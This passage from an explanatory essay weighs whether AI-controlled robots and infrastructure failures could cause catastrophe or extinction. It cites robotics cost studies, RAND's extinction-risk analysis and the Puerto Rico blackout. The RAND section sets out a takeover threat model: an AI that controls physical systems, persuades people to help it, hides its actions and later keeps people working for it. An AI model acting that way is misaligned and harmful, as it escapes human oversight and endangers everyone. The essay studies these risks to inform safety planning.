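Current robotics limits both how many machines an adversary could take over and what those machines could do. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots can perform about three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, which take up 34% of all working hours, but mostly in limited settings. They can do little of the work of nurses or general repairers. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026), a separate index covering 774 occupations, also measures what is technically possible. It presents its results as an upper bound because they leave out cost, readiness and actual use.

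Cost is the tighter limit for now. Anthropic estimates that robots are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. A robot can weld, for example, but automating a welder's whole job, including moving large parts and climbing ladders, would cost about five times as much as employing a person, according to 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*. If prices kept falling at their past rate of about 3% a year, the share would take 40 years to reach 10%.

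That forecast depends heavily on the past trend. If prices fall by 3% a year, they drop by about 70% in 40 years, but at 10% a year the same drop would take only about 12. Cost also matters less for some of the dangers than for employment. A hijacker does not pay for the robots, and a ruler who wants soldiers that never refuse orders may not mind if they cost more than people.

Better AI does not remove every obstacle at once. Claude models controlling a robot dog in a 2026 test still struggled to move a beach ball precisely, and Anthropic wrote that language models were far from having solved robotics. It also saw a familiar pattern, in which models first help people with a task, then need help from people, and finally do most of it themselves. Robots' clumsiness is therefore a reason to expect less harm now, but designers of a plant that will operate for 30 years cannot count on it lasting.

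### Whether failed infrastructure could threaten civilisation

An event that kills fifty people, or even fifty thousand, is still very far from one that ends civilisation. RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change. Vermeer, who led the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team found this immensely hard but could not rule it out. People are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered for most disasters to reach them all. The AI would need four things:

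- the aim of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide its actions
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

The Sociable also reports that, according to the study, AI could cause considerable devastation short of extinction if it had enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

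Human checkpoints in industry are relevant to the middle two of these conditions. Robotics is relevant to the last, because an AI that depends on power stations cannot yet do without the people who repair them. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit organisation, objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI in lasting control could wait, making people do the work for as long as it needed them. The objection is sound if the AI already has that control, but an infrastructure failure does not by itself give an AI control.

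The study did not treat the loss of infrastructure as a separate route to extinction, so it leaves open how bad that loss could be. William Graham, who chaired an American commission on electromagnetic attacks, gave one of the most pessimistic answers at a congressional hearing in 2008. He suggested that without its infrastructure the United States might support only about 30 million people, a tenth of its population at the time. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) give a more moderate warning that failures of advanced AI could widely disrupt essential services and worsen weaknesses elsewhere.

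Sienicki and Sienicki reply that even widespread failure does not show that a collapse would be permanent. Anyone who predicts a permanent collapse must also explain why repair, outside help and adaptation would all fail. They add that a society that has not recovered by a given time may still recover later.

Experience supports this view more than Graham's. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, it took about 11 months to restore power to nearly everyone. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in roughly the first six months, or about one in 1,100 inhabitants, though some of those deaths had causes other than the loss of power. That toll far exceeds the fifty-death threshold for a catastrophe, but Puerto Rican society survived.

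Puerto Rico also received crews, fuel and equipment from the mainland. If one fault stopped power, transport and communications across a continent, much less help would be available, and no modern country has experienced that. Graham's estimate in effect assumes that nothing gets repaired, so the dispute depends largely on how many people could still do repairs. Vermeer and colleagues point out that such people may be scarce if robots have taken over repair work, and the fault that stops the plants might stop those robots too.
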